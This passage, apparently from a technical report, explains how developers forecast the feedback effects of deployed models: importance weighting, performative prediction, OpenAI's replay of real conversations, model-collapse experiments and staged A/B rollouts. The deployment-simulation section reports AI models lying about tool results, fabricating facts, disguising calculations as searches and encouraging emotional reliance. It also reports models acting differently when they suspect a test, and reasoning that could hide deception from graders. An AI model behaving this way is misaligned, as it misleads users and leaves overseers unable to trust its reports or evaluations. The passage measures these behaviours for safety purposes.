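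Suppose an app chose sport videos at random for 200 of 1,000 recommendations. Users clicked 20 of the sport videos and 40 of the 800 others, an overall click rate of 6%. A new model would recommend sport 60% of the time. Each sport record therefore gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and every other record gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The new model's estimated click rate is (20 × 3 + 40 × 0.5)/1,000, or 8%.

If the old app never recommended sport, there are no sport records to weight, and the formula would divide by zero. If it rarely recommended sport, the estimate is unreliable. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were sport videos. Each would have a weight of 60, so each click on one would add 6 percentage points to the estimate. If the true click rate for sport videos is 10%, there is a 35% chance that nobody clicks on any of the ten, and the estimate is then about 2% instead of 8%. The old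 app also needs to have tried the action on each kind of user. If it recommended sport only to football fans, even a large number of sport records would not show how other people would respond.

Bottou and colleagues handle this by dropping the records with the largest weights and calculating how much the missing part could change the estimate. In the example with ten sport videos, the remaining records account for 2 percentage points of the new click rate. The logs contain almost no information about the other 60% of recommendations, so the true rate could be anywhere between 2% and 62%. When the range is this wide, showing more sport videos at random is more useful than collecting more records in the same way.

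Bottou and colleagues tested the method on Bing, which requires ads to reach a minimum score before they can appear above the search results. For five weeks, they multiplied this minimum by a random number on each page, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. They used 22 million of these pages to estimate the number of ads, clicks and revenue under other minimums. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate set of pages that ran over the same period with the minimum about 18% lower. The uncertainty grew sharply outside the range the random numbers had covered.

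The test validated only the direct effect. Bing assigned page views to the two sets regardless of who was searching, so the same person could see both versions, and any slow change in that person's habits would affect both. Importance weighting assumes that one choice does not influence later ones. In the sport example, this means assuming that users click on 10% of sport videos however many they see. If exposure creates interest, the estimate of 8% is too low, and the calculation cannot detect the error. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend tracking other measures alongside clicks and revenue, such as human judges' ratings of how relevant the ads are, because a system can earn more now in ways that annoy users and later drive them away.

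### Separating a prediction from the person it describes

Many deployed models involve no randomness. A bank's model gives identical applicants identical scores, so its records never show how the same kind of person fares after a different prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when such records can still reveal the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. An example is the outcome loop in lending, where a forecast of default raises the borrower's interest rate and so affects the chance of default.

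The outcome can be modeled as y = g(x, ŷ) plus random noise, where x is the person's features and ŷ is the prediction. A developer who knew g could insert a new model's predictions and calculate the outcomes before deploying that model.

Different versions of g can fit the same records. Suppose the true rule is y = x + 0.5ŷ and the old model always predicts ŷ = 2x. Every record then has y = 2x, which also fits a rule where features alone determine the outcome (y = 2x) and one where the prediction alone does (y = ŷ). If a new model predicts 3x, the outcomes under the three rules are 2.5x, 2x and 3x respectively, and more records from the old model would not show which rule is right. The old model is a stable point, since its predictions are always correct, but the gain of 0.5 cannot be estimated from its records.

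Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that any one of three conditions can be enough to recover g:

- The old model adds randomness to its predictions, for example to protect people's privacy. Similar people then receive different predictions, and differences in their outcomes show the effect. The estimate holds for a new model only if the old one sometimes made the same predictions for the same kind of person.
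- The old model is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcomes, which the paper calls overparameterisation. Suppose that the model predicts ŷ = x + x² and the developer knows that the direct link is a straight line. With the same true rule as before, the records show y = 1.5x + 0.5x². Only the prediction can have caused the curve, so its effect must be 0.5.
- The old model makes discrete predictions, such as "high risk" or "low risk", while people's features vary continuously. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, so a jump in outcomes at that point must come from the prediction.

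Without randomness, the developer has to rely on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the records. If the direct link were curved, a developer using the calculation with x² would wrongly attribute that curve to the prediction. A jump at the cut-off measures the effect on borderline applicants, and applying it to everyone else assumes that a prediction affects all people equally. Randomness is safer but not always available, for instance because regulations stop lenders from assigning interest rates at random.

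Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the idea on American census data, to which they added an artificial effect of predictions on outcomes. They trained a second model that received a person's features and the recorded prediction. When one of the conditions held, this model forecast outcomes under a new model about as well as a model trained on data generated under the new one. When none held, including the recorded prediction made the forecasts worse. These tests check the mathematics, but they don't show how strongly real borrowers or pupils respond to predictions, because the researchers chose the effect themselves.

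These methods work only if the developer saved the predictions. Suppose a prediction changes the outcome by α times its size, as in the rule above, with α = 0.5. A developer who forecasts outcomes under a new model using only features and past outcomes will have an extra average squared error of α²d², where d² is the average squared difference between the new and old predictions. If the predictions differ by 2, the extra error is 0.25 × 4 = 1, even with unlimited data. Few public datasets contain the predictions that people received. Developers can easily save predictions when they are made, but usually cannot reconstruct them years later unless they have kept every version of the model and its inputs.

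The method covers only an outcome loop. It assumes that predictions do not change people's features, so it does not account for applicants who open new credit lines to improve their scores. It also assumes that a prediction about one person affects nobody else.

### Advertisers who change their bids

Bottou and colleagues also proposed a way to account for how people react to the system. Search engines sell ads by auction, and advertisers adjust their bids according to the clicks they get and the prices they pay. A change in the ranking model therefore leads to new bids, which change the ranking again.

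The method assumes that advertisers have already settled on the bids that suit them best. It then estimates where the bids would settle after a small change in the ranking model:

1. Estimate how much a click is worth to each advertiser. Someone who has settled on a bid has nothing to gain by raising it slightly, so the extra clicks must be worth what they would cost. If a slightly higher bid would bring 10 more clicks for another $20, a click is worth about $2.
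2. Calculate how each advertiser's best bid would change, taking into account that the others' bids change too.
3. Add the effect of the new bids to the direct effect of the ranking change.

For example, suppose a change directly raises revenue by $100 a day. If advertisers respond by lowering their bids by 3 cents, and each cent of that reduction costs the search engine $20 a day, the total gain is $40 a day.

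The search engine cannot randomly change advertisers' bids to learn the effect of a higher bid. But it ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, so small random changes to the predicted chance affect the ranking in the same way as random changes to the bids.

Importance weighting estimates only the direct effect. This method also includes the effect that returns through the loop, because it solves for bids that no advertiser would want to change again. It works only for small changes and for advertisers whose ads appear often enough to estimate what a click is worth to them, and it leaves out new advertisers the change might attract. It also becomes unreliable when a small change in ranking would cause a very large change in bids, for the same reason that a/(1 − g) is unreliable when the gain g is close to 1.

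The Bing test assumed that advertisers did not react, so it did not check this part of the work. Bottou and colleagues suggested treating users' willingness to return and click in the same way, but wrote that this programme had "not yet been fully realized". They considered modelling users' habits directly by linking all the pages one person sees. Such linking is fairly easy for a half-hour session but practically impossible for several weeks, roughly the time that effects on satisfaction take to become measurable.

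### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Importance weighting is poorly suited to chatbots, which can write an enormous number of different replies. If a new model were just 5% more likely than the old one to choose each word of a 500-word reply, the weight for that reply would be 1.05 to the power of 500, or about 39 billion. A developer can instead have the new model write its own reply to an old conversation and then judge that reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this:

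1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information. OpenAI uses only conversations from people who allow it to use their data for improving models.
2. Delete the chatbot's last reply but keep everything before it, which serves as the opening.
3. Have the unreleased model write a new reply.
4. Use automated graders to check the replies for known kinds of unwanted behaviour and to search for new ones.
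5. Calculate how often each behaviour occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
6. After release, measure the same behaviours in real conversations and compare.

Because the openings come from real people, they represent unusual users in roughly their true proportions, at least among those who share their data. Simulated users often lack that variety. The model is also less likely to treat the exchange as a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones and nearly all examples from conventional test sets as tests when OpenAI asked it to tell tests from real use.

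The method cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Some behaviours are hard to recognise from the reply alone, so OpenAI's graders also read the model's written reasoning. The graders could still miss deception if that reasoning did not reveal the model's intentions.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations with successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. It made its forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively. It registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026, but replaced them in April after improving the simulation. The April forecasts therefore came after launch, but the team made them before looking at the results from real use.

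OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

The method was best at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI compared it with its existing test, a set of deliberately challenging prompts, on nine kinds of disallowed content over three model changes. In 13 of these 27 comparisons, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Part of this gap comes from extremist content, where the challenging prompts produced no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change three times. Without extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the prompts in 7.

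The main registered test for GPT-5.4 was harder to pass. It compared the forecasts with the assumption that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better overall than this assumption. It scored better on 11 and worse on 9, including some with large errors. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
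|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browsing tool to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low, while an estimate that assumed no change from the previous rate would have been about 3 times too low. However, when OpenAI simulated the earlier release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced this behaviour, it found that its automated search would have caught the problem before launch.

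Assuming that each rate will stay the same is a strong baseline because many rates change little between similar models, but it can never predict a change. For a launch decision, the simulation's correct warning about lying with tools may matter more than several small errors on stable behaviours. The missed rise in emotional reliance is more worrying for anyone studying feedback, because this category covers replies that encourage people to depend on the chatbot.

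### Errors from the environment and from changed openings

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, for example in how a search tool responds, or because people start different conversations with the new model. OpenAI measured these two errors separately after release. To measure the environment error, it had a released model answer openings from its own conversations in the simulated environment, then compared the results with what the model had done in those conversations. The openings were the same, so apart from chance, any difference came from the environment. To measure the error from changed openings, it compared the same model's answers to openings from before and after its release, in the same simulated environment.

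Suppose a behaviour really occurs 30 times in 100,000 replies. The simulation produces 20 cases when the openings come from the new model's conversations and 16 when they come from the old model's. The environment error is a factor of 30/20 = 1.5, and the openings error is a factor of 20/16 = 1.25. Together they make the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.9.

In OpenAI's results, much of the error came from the environment, especially in the worst forecasts. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of a factor of 1.2 in a simulation of GPT-5.5. OpenAI forecasts changes by comparing simulations of the new and old models on the same openings, so that errors common to both largely cancel. But it had altered the simulation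 too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

The environment is hardest to reproduce for coding agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in a single task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code and records of past responses. When a judge model was given a real and a simulated recording and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model did not have the code and records, the figure was 11.6%.

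OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this version to 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original recordings, which came from several models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast will be too optimistic. The difference in flagged misbehaviour remained after OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had written that it suspected a test, but a model can suspect one without writing so.

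Outsiders can use the method on public conversations, though the estimates are less accurate. OpenAI tried it with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

### The part of the loop that stays fixed

Deployment simulation replaces the model's reply but leaves the user's side of the conversation unchanged. In the notation used earlier for held-out tests, it measures the new model θ on D(φ), the conversations that people had with the old model φ. It is more realistic than most held-out tests but, like them, doesn't measure how the new model would change the conversations. For a chatbot that flatters people, it could estimate how much more often the new version would flatter them, which is the direct effect a. It could not show whether flattered users would send more messages that invite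 flattery, or what a later model would learn from them. Forecasting the whole loop would require estimating both of these separately.

The openings also contain the old model's earlier replies. After release, the new model will write every reply in a conversation, and people may respond differently from the start. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI simulated several turns instead of one, but this did not meaningfully improve its estimates. This suggests that one turn is often enough to estimate the average rates of these 20 behaviours, though feedback within conversations could still be strong. Simulated users tend to be too cooperative, so errors in their messages could cancel any benefit from the additional turns, and an average over all conversations can hide a strong effect in a few long ones.

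The error from changed openings gives some evidence about how people respond. It comes from comparing the same model on conversations from before and after its release, so it estimates the effect of deployment, Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)), using the rate of unwanted behaviour instead of the average error. Much of the total error came from the environment rather than from changed openings, so the mix of conversations probably did not change dramatically between these releases.

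That evidence covers only a short period and a few similar models. The GPT-5.4 conversations took place one to three weeks after release, which is too early to observe most changes in habits. School terms, news events and new tools also change what people ask, whichever model they use. The typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week under the same model than it changed from one model to the next. Users could also become more dependent on a chatbot without any of the 20 rates changing.

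A developer could learn more by running the same model, in the same environment, on conversation openings from each month after a release. Any trend in that model's rate of unwanted behaviour would then come from chance or from changes in the conversations people start. To find out how much of the trend the released model had caused, the developer would still need to compare its users with similar users who had kept the old model.

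## Testing what happens when a model trains on its own output

Replaying old conversations cannot show what a later model would learn from the new model's replies. Those replies can return as training data through the web, product logs or labels. People publish generated text on websites, where developers' crawlers collect it. Product logs store replies alongside users' messages, and some developers train on these logs, with or without users' ratings. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives an example involving labels: a photo app suggests tags, users post photos with those tags, and the next version of the tagger learns from the posts. If the tagger labels female doctors as nurses, the mistake enters the data as if a person had made it.

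A model trained on web pages can already take in a large amount of AI-generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

The main worry is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose information about the real data, usually starting with rare cases.

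### A chain of small models

A developer can rehearse this loop before a release with models small enough to train many times:

1. Train a small model on real data and measure its error on held-out real data.
2. Have the model generate a new dataset.
3. Mix the generated data with real data and train a new model on the mixture.
4. Measure the new model on the same real test data, then return to step 2.

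A parallel chain that receives the same amount of data, all of it real, shows how much the error would have changed anyway. The developer has to make five choices:

- The share of generated data in each mixture.
- Whether each new dataset replaces the old data or accumulates alongside it.
- Which filters to apply to the generated data, ideally the ones the developer uses in practice.
- The sampling settings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program can draw from these probabilities or favour the likeliest words, for example by lowering a setting called temperature. Beam search compares several continuations and keeps the most probable.
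- The number of generations, which should cover the retrainings in the period of the forecast.

Average error can stay steady while a model gets worse at rare cases, so the developer should measure those separately.

### The simplest case

Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. Draw n numbers from it and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Then draw n numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and so on.

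The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, this estimate is slightly too low on average. The expected variance after t rounds is

E[v(t)] = (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the expected variance, leaving about 37% after 100 rounds. Most runs lose more than this, because a few with unusually high variance raise the average. The median run has only about 13% left. With n = 10,000, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still 99% of its starting value.

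Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the fitted variance eventually shrinks to zero even when the estimates are unbiased. The fitted mean also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the true mean grows without limit.

A small amount of real data makes a large difference. If 10 of the 100 numbers in each round come from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its true value.

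Rare items disappear in a similar way. A phrase that occurs in one sentence in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences. If it is absent and the next model reproduces the frequencies in that sample, the phrase never returns. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the time until only one item remains grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With as much text as the web contains, this simple process could continue for trillions of models before approaching total collapse, but rare items would disappear much sooner.

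### Replacing the old data

Shumailov and colleagues tested replacement on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. After fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles, they gave it each 64-token passage of the training set (a token is a word or part of one) and had it generate the next 64 tokens. They then fine-tuned the next model on this artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original.

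Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on real articles; lower perplexity means better predictions. Fine-tuning on real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. They reported a performance loss of 20 to 28 points in chains that kept none of the original data. Within nine generations, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not explain all of the improvement.

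The researchers' sampling method, beam search, probably made the collapse worse because it favours probable text and so leaves out some of the variety the model has learned.

### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the previous data (replacement) or was added to it (accumulation). The table gives the cross-entropy loss on test stories, where lower is better.

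| Model and temperature | First model | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing | Tenth, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters, 1.0 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

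Replacement increased the error in every case, and much faster at the lower temperature. Accumulation slightly reduced it. By the fourth generation, the accumulating models had four times as much data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried replacing the old data with a generated dataset of that size. The 9-million-parameter model's error still rose, to 2.18. The small gains under accumulation may come from longer training, since no comparison chain was trained on equally large amounts of real data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment did not test whether accumulation preserves the full variety of human writing.

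A simpler model, linear regression, shows why accumulation helps. If c is the first model's error, the error of the nth model is

replacement: c · n

accumulation: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c · π²/6 ≈ 1.64c

When each generation's data replaces the earlier data, every generation adds the same amount of new error. When the data accumulates, the ith dataset makes up only 1/i of the total when it is added, so its random noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the first model's if data is replaced and 1.63 times if it accumulates. If each generation trains only on generated data, but on more of it each time, the squared error is 5.2 times the first model's and continues to grow slowly.

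A bounded error can still be serious, since the limit allows it to rise by up to 64%. In an experiment with face images, accumulation kept the main differences between people, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear from the generated pictures.

### When a bias stays bounded

Taori and Hashimoto asked how far a bias can grow when old data stay in the training set. In each round, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and the developer retrains the model on all the data collected so far. Here δ (delta) is the most that training can add to a bias already in the data. For example, if 70% of the people in a set of photos are women and the trained model labels 90% of the people as women, training has added 20 percentage points.

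In the long run, the share k/(m + k) of the data carries the model's bias, b, and training adds at most δ. Therefore b ≤ δ + b · k/(m + k), which gives

b ≤ δ · (m + k)/m

This is the earlier formula a/(1 − g), with δ as the direct effect and the model-labelled share as the gain. The bias can reach at most 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples, and at most 5δ if it labels 80%.

Taori and Hashimoto compared this limit with the results of three experiments. In the first, half of the images showed dogs, and an image classifier labelled 80% of the new examples. Over about 90 rounds, the share of images it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points, which was within the limit. Its overall accuracy improved by 1.6 points.

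The second experiment used photos of activities in which women were already over-represented, such as cooking. People had labelled 70% of the subjects as female and the first model labelled 90% as female, so δ was about 20 points. Even when the model labelled only half of the new examples, the limit was above 100%, so it ruled nothing out. The share labelled female reached 95% within 16 rounds in that case, and 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new examples.

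In the third experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences, and the researchers used the number of quotation marks per completion as a sign of repetitive text. Human completions averaged 0.1. When the model chose randomly among the more likely words, its average rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the theory's limit for that number of rounds. That limit depends on δ staying small whatever the training data, which beam search does not ensure.

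Suppose a set of photos shows doctors and nurses that a model can't tell apart, and two thirds of the photos show nurses. A model that always picks the most likely label calls everyone a nurse, whereas one that draws labels at random in proportion to their probability calls two thirds of them nurses. Random labelling preserves the balance but is less accurate for individual photos.

A developer can estimate δ from the first model alone, before training a chain. The estimate may be too low, because the model could add more bias to later datasets than it did to the first.

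### The dispute over realistic mixtures

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that keeping real data may not be enough to prevent model collapse. In their regression model, when as little as 1% of the training data is generated, adding more data of the same mixture can eventually stop improving performance.

Larger experiments with language models have had better results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of web text and generated text. When the dataset was large, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually about 30%.

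The type of generated text mattered a lot. Models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse than those trained on web text. A mixture with 33% textbooks beat web text alone once the dataset exceeded about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with 67% did not.

These results show that generated data need not harm the next model, but they cover only one generation. Rephrased pages also keep much of their human authors' content. Because the comparison was with unfiltered web text, some of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad pages. Generated text that people publish for reasons other than training models could be less useful.

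Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace all earlier data with model output, since developers don't discard the existing web after training a model. When new data are added to the old, they don't expect error to grow without limit, but they do expect some rare cases to be lost.

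Accumulating data does not guarantee that a model will avoid collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum likelihood can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but only under certain technical assumptions. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly.

### Whether filters would remove generated text

Developers can try to filter out generated text before training, but current filters miss some of it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced a page of machine-made nonsense into FineWeb, a public training dataset. FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. FineWeb's filtering kept 3.0% of the archived pages of this kind. Fluent text from a modern language model would probably pass more easily.

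Specialised detectors also miss generated text. When Visokay and colleagues tested one called Binoculars on languages other than English, it caught only 15% of the generated text. A chain test is a good way to measure such errors, because the developer knows which texts a model wrote and can count how many the detector misses.

### From a small chain to a real release

A developer should run several chains with different shares of generated data, because the future share is unknown. Under Taori and Hashimoto's formula, the limit on a bias is 1.3δ if models produce 25% of new data, but 5δ if they produce 80%. The web average is only a rough guide to the right share, which depends on the sites a developer uses. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites contain text that a model generated or edited, compared with 27.5% on the least connected. They also count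 pages, including old ones, rather than new words. Most chains use a random sample of outputs, whereas people choose which outputs to publish.

A test that trains a developer's models only on their own output also leaves out the effects of other developers' models. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) trained three copies of OPT-350m for 15 generations. Each started with its own set of science or maths questions, and all three later learned from a shared pool of generated answers. When half of the training data came from this pool, the models improved on one another's subjects but became more alike. A test with a single model would miss both effects.

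Small models may also be poor guides to large ones. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, four generations of replacement raised the error by 0.66 for a Llama 2 model with 12 million parameters and by 0.53 for one with 126 million, so the damage was somewhat smaller in the larger model. But Dohmatob and colleagues found that larger models can make collapse worse, although their theory predicts that this effect may reverse in very large models.

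Kang and colleagues tested such a forecast by using models with up to 2 billion parameters to predict the error of models with 3 billion. The predictions were accurate to within about 0.3%. However, the difference in size was small, and the test covered average error after one generation, not the loss of rare cases over many generations. The best share of generated text also changed with scale. For web pages rewritten as questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest tests towards 30% in larger ones, so a developer who relied on the smallest model would have included too much generated text. Running the chain at several sizes would reveal such a trend, but would not show whether it continues up to the size of the released model.

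## Staged rollouts and what small releases can measure

Retraining experiments with small models leave out real users, and the most direct way to include them is to release the new model to a few people first. A staged rollout is a release to a growing share of users, with measurement and a chance to stop at each stage. It gives evidence before full launch, but only after some people have used the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a 1% test would have reached about five million people.

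### From internal use to full release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the order in which the company usually tests a new model. The model first goes through automated tests, safety tests and long hands-on sessions with experienced staff. OpenAI then runs a small A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new model and others to the old one. It compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies shown side by side, and how much they use the product.

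*Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that LinkedIn starts every new feature at about 1% of users and moves through 5%, 10% and 25% before it reaches 50%. The small stages limit the damage from faults. LinkedIn measures the feature's effect at 50%, where two equal groups give the most precise comparison.

| Stage | Who uses the new model | What the developer can learn | Decision |
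|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and hired testers | Known faults, and whether the behaviour seems wrong | Fix it, or let outsiders in |
| First test | About 1% of users | Serious faults, first reactions | Stop or widen |
| Growing shares | 5%, 10%, 25% | Whether the effect changes as more people join | Pause or widen |
| Half | 50% | The difference between the two models, most precisely | Launch or drop |
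| Full release | Nearly everyone, with a small group kept on the old model | Slow changes in habits | Keep or roll back |

### How pooled data hide the loop

Suppose again that a new recommender has a direct effect a of 10 minutes of viewing a week and a gain g of 0.5, so that by the 1/(1 − g) formula its total effect after full release is 20 minutes. Now give the new model to a share p of users, leave the old model unchanged for everyone else, and retrain the new model on everybody's data. Only a share p of the data carries the change, so the gain falls to p·g and the total effect is

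a/(1 − p·g)

| Share with the new model | Multiple of the direct effect, g = 0.5 | Multiple of the direct effect, g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 1.009 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 |

At a 10% share, the two loops produce 10.5 and 11 minutes of viewing, a difference that a developer could easily miss in a test. After full release, they produce 20 and 100 minutes. With g = 0.9 and a 10% share, viewing also rises from 10 to 10.9 minutes after one retraining and then barely changes, so a developer might conclude that the loop will have no further effect.

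Many companies also retrain the old model on the pooled data, which makes the loop even harder to see. At a 50% share with g = 0.5, users of the old model end up watching 5 minutes more than before, because their recommendations now reflect what the other group watched. Users of the new model watch 15 minutes more. The difference between the groups is 10 minutes, which is exactly the direct effect. Under the linear rule, this difference is the same at every share, so a bigger test of this kind cannot reveal the loop, and neither can a longer one.

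Statisticians call it interference when one group's treatment affects the other group's results. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) named interference through shared training data "symbiosis bias". They argue that an A/B test should measure the feedback loop within each algorithm but suppress feedback between the two algorithms.

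Brennan and colleagues' field evidence comes from a recommender used by millions of people. Whole countries got either the usual algorithm or one that promoted recently published content. Engagement with recent content also rose in countries that kept the usual algorithm, and it rose more where people had previously watched the same things as people in the treated countries. They say this before-and-after correlation is not fully rigorous evidence. A trend shared by similar countries could explain it, but such a trend would probably have appeared among the treated countries too, where the correlation was close to zero.

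### When the test picks the worse algorithm

Shared data can shrink an estimate, and Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that it can also make the worse of two algorithms look better.

Suppose 80% of viewers like one video and 20% like another. A "greedy" algorithm tries each video once, then always shows the one with the better record so far. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the first viewer of the good video dislikes it and the first viewer of the bad one likes it. The algorithm then never shows the good video again, because its record stays at zero while the bad video's stays above zero. An algorithm that still tries both videos occasionally will show the bad one to some viewers, but it corrects such mistakes.

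In an A/B test with pooled data, the greedy algorithm also learns from the careful algorithm's trials, so it corrects its mistakes without incurring the trials' losses and wins the test. After full release, it no longer has data from those trials, and its losses grow in proportion to the number of users. This reversal happens when the worse algorithm explores too little. Li and colleagues found that the test still ranks the two correctly when the worse one explores too much, at least for the standard algorithms they studied.

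### Separate data and weighted data

One remedy is to train each model only on its own users' data. All of the new model's data then reflect the change, and its gain returns to g even in a small test. But a model trained on 1% of the data may perform worse simply because it has less to learn from. Brennan and colleagues point out that this handicap differs between the two models, especially when the groups are unequal in size. One solution is to give 2% of users the new model and another 2% a separately trained copy of the old one, while the remaining 96% keep the usual system and stay out of the comparison.

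Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes using all the data but weighting it. An additional model estimates the probability P that a record with given features came from the new model's group. If a share p of users has the new model, each record gets a weight of

P/p when training the new model, and (1 − P)/(1 − p) when training the old one

Suppose that 20% of users have the new model, but 30% of the records about long videos come from them. Every record about long videos then gets a weight of 1.5 in training the new model and 0.875 in training the old one. If the two models produce identical data, every weight is 1 and both models train on all the records.

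Si compared four methods in a simulated video app with 1.28 million users per test. The new system gave slightly less weight to the chance that a viewer finishes a video, so it should recommend fewer short ones. The table shows each method's errors over 100 simulated tests, in percentage points, in estimating the change in the share of short videos. The last column comes from tests comparing two identical systems, where any significant difference is a false alarm.

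| Training during the test | Average error, 50% share | Standard deviation, 50% share | Average error, 20% share | Standard deviation, 20% share | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | +1.8 | 0.2 | +1.7 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining | +1.1 | 0.1 | +1.3 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Weighting gave the smallest average error, and separate data lost their advantage when the new model had only 20% of users. The false alarms are a serious weakness of both methods. The usual significance test treats users as independent, but everyone in a group shares one model, so a chance error in that model shifts all their results together. With separate data, the estimates varied about 15 times as much as the usual formula implied. A developer using either method needs to measure this variation, for instance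 by running several copies of the same system side by side.

Weighting also depends on the features. If the new model changes how people respond to the same video, the additional model must account for their responses too.

### Randomising whole regions

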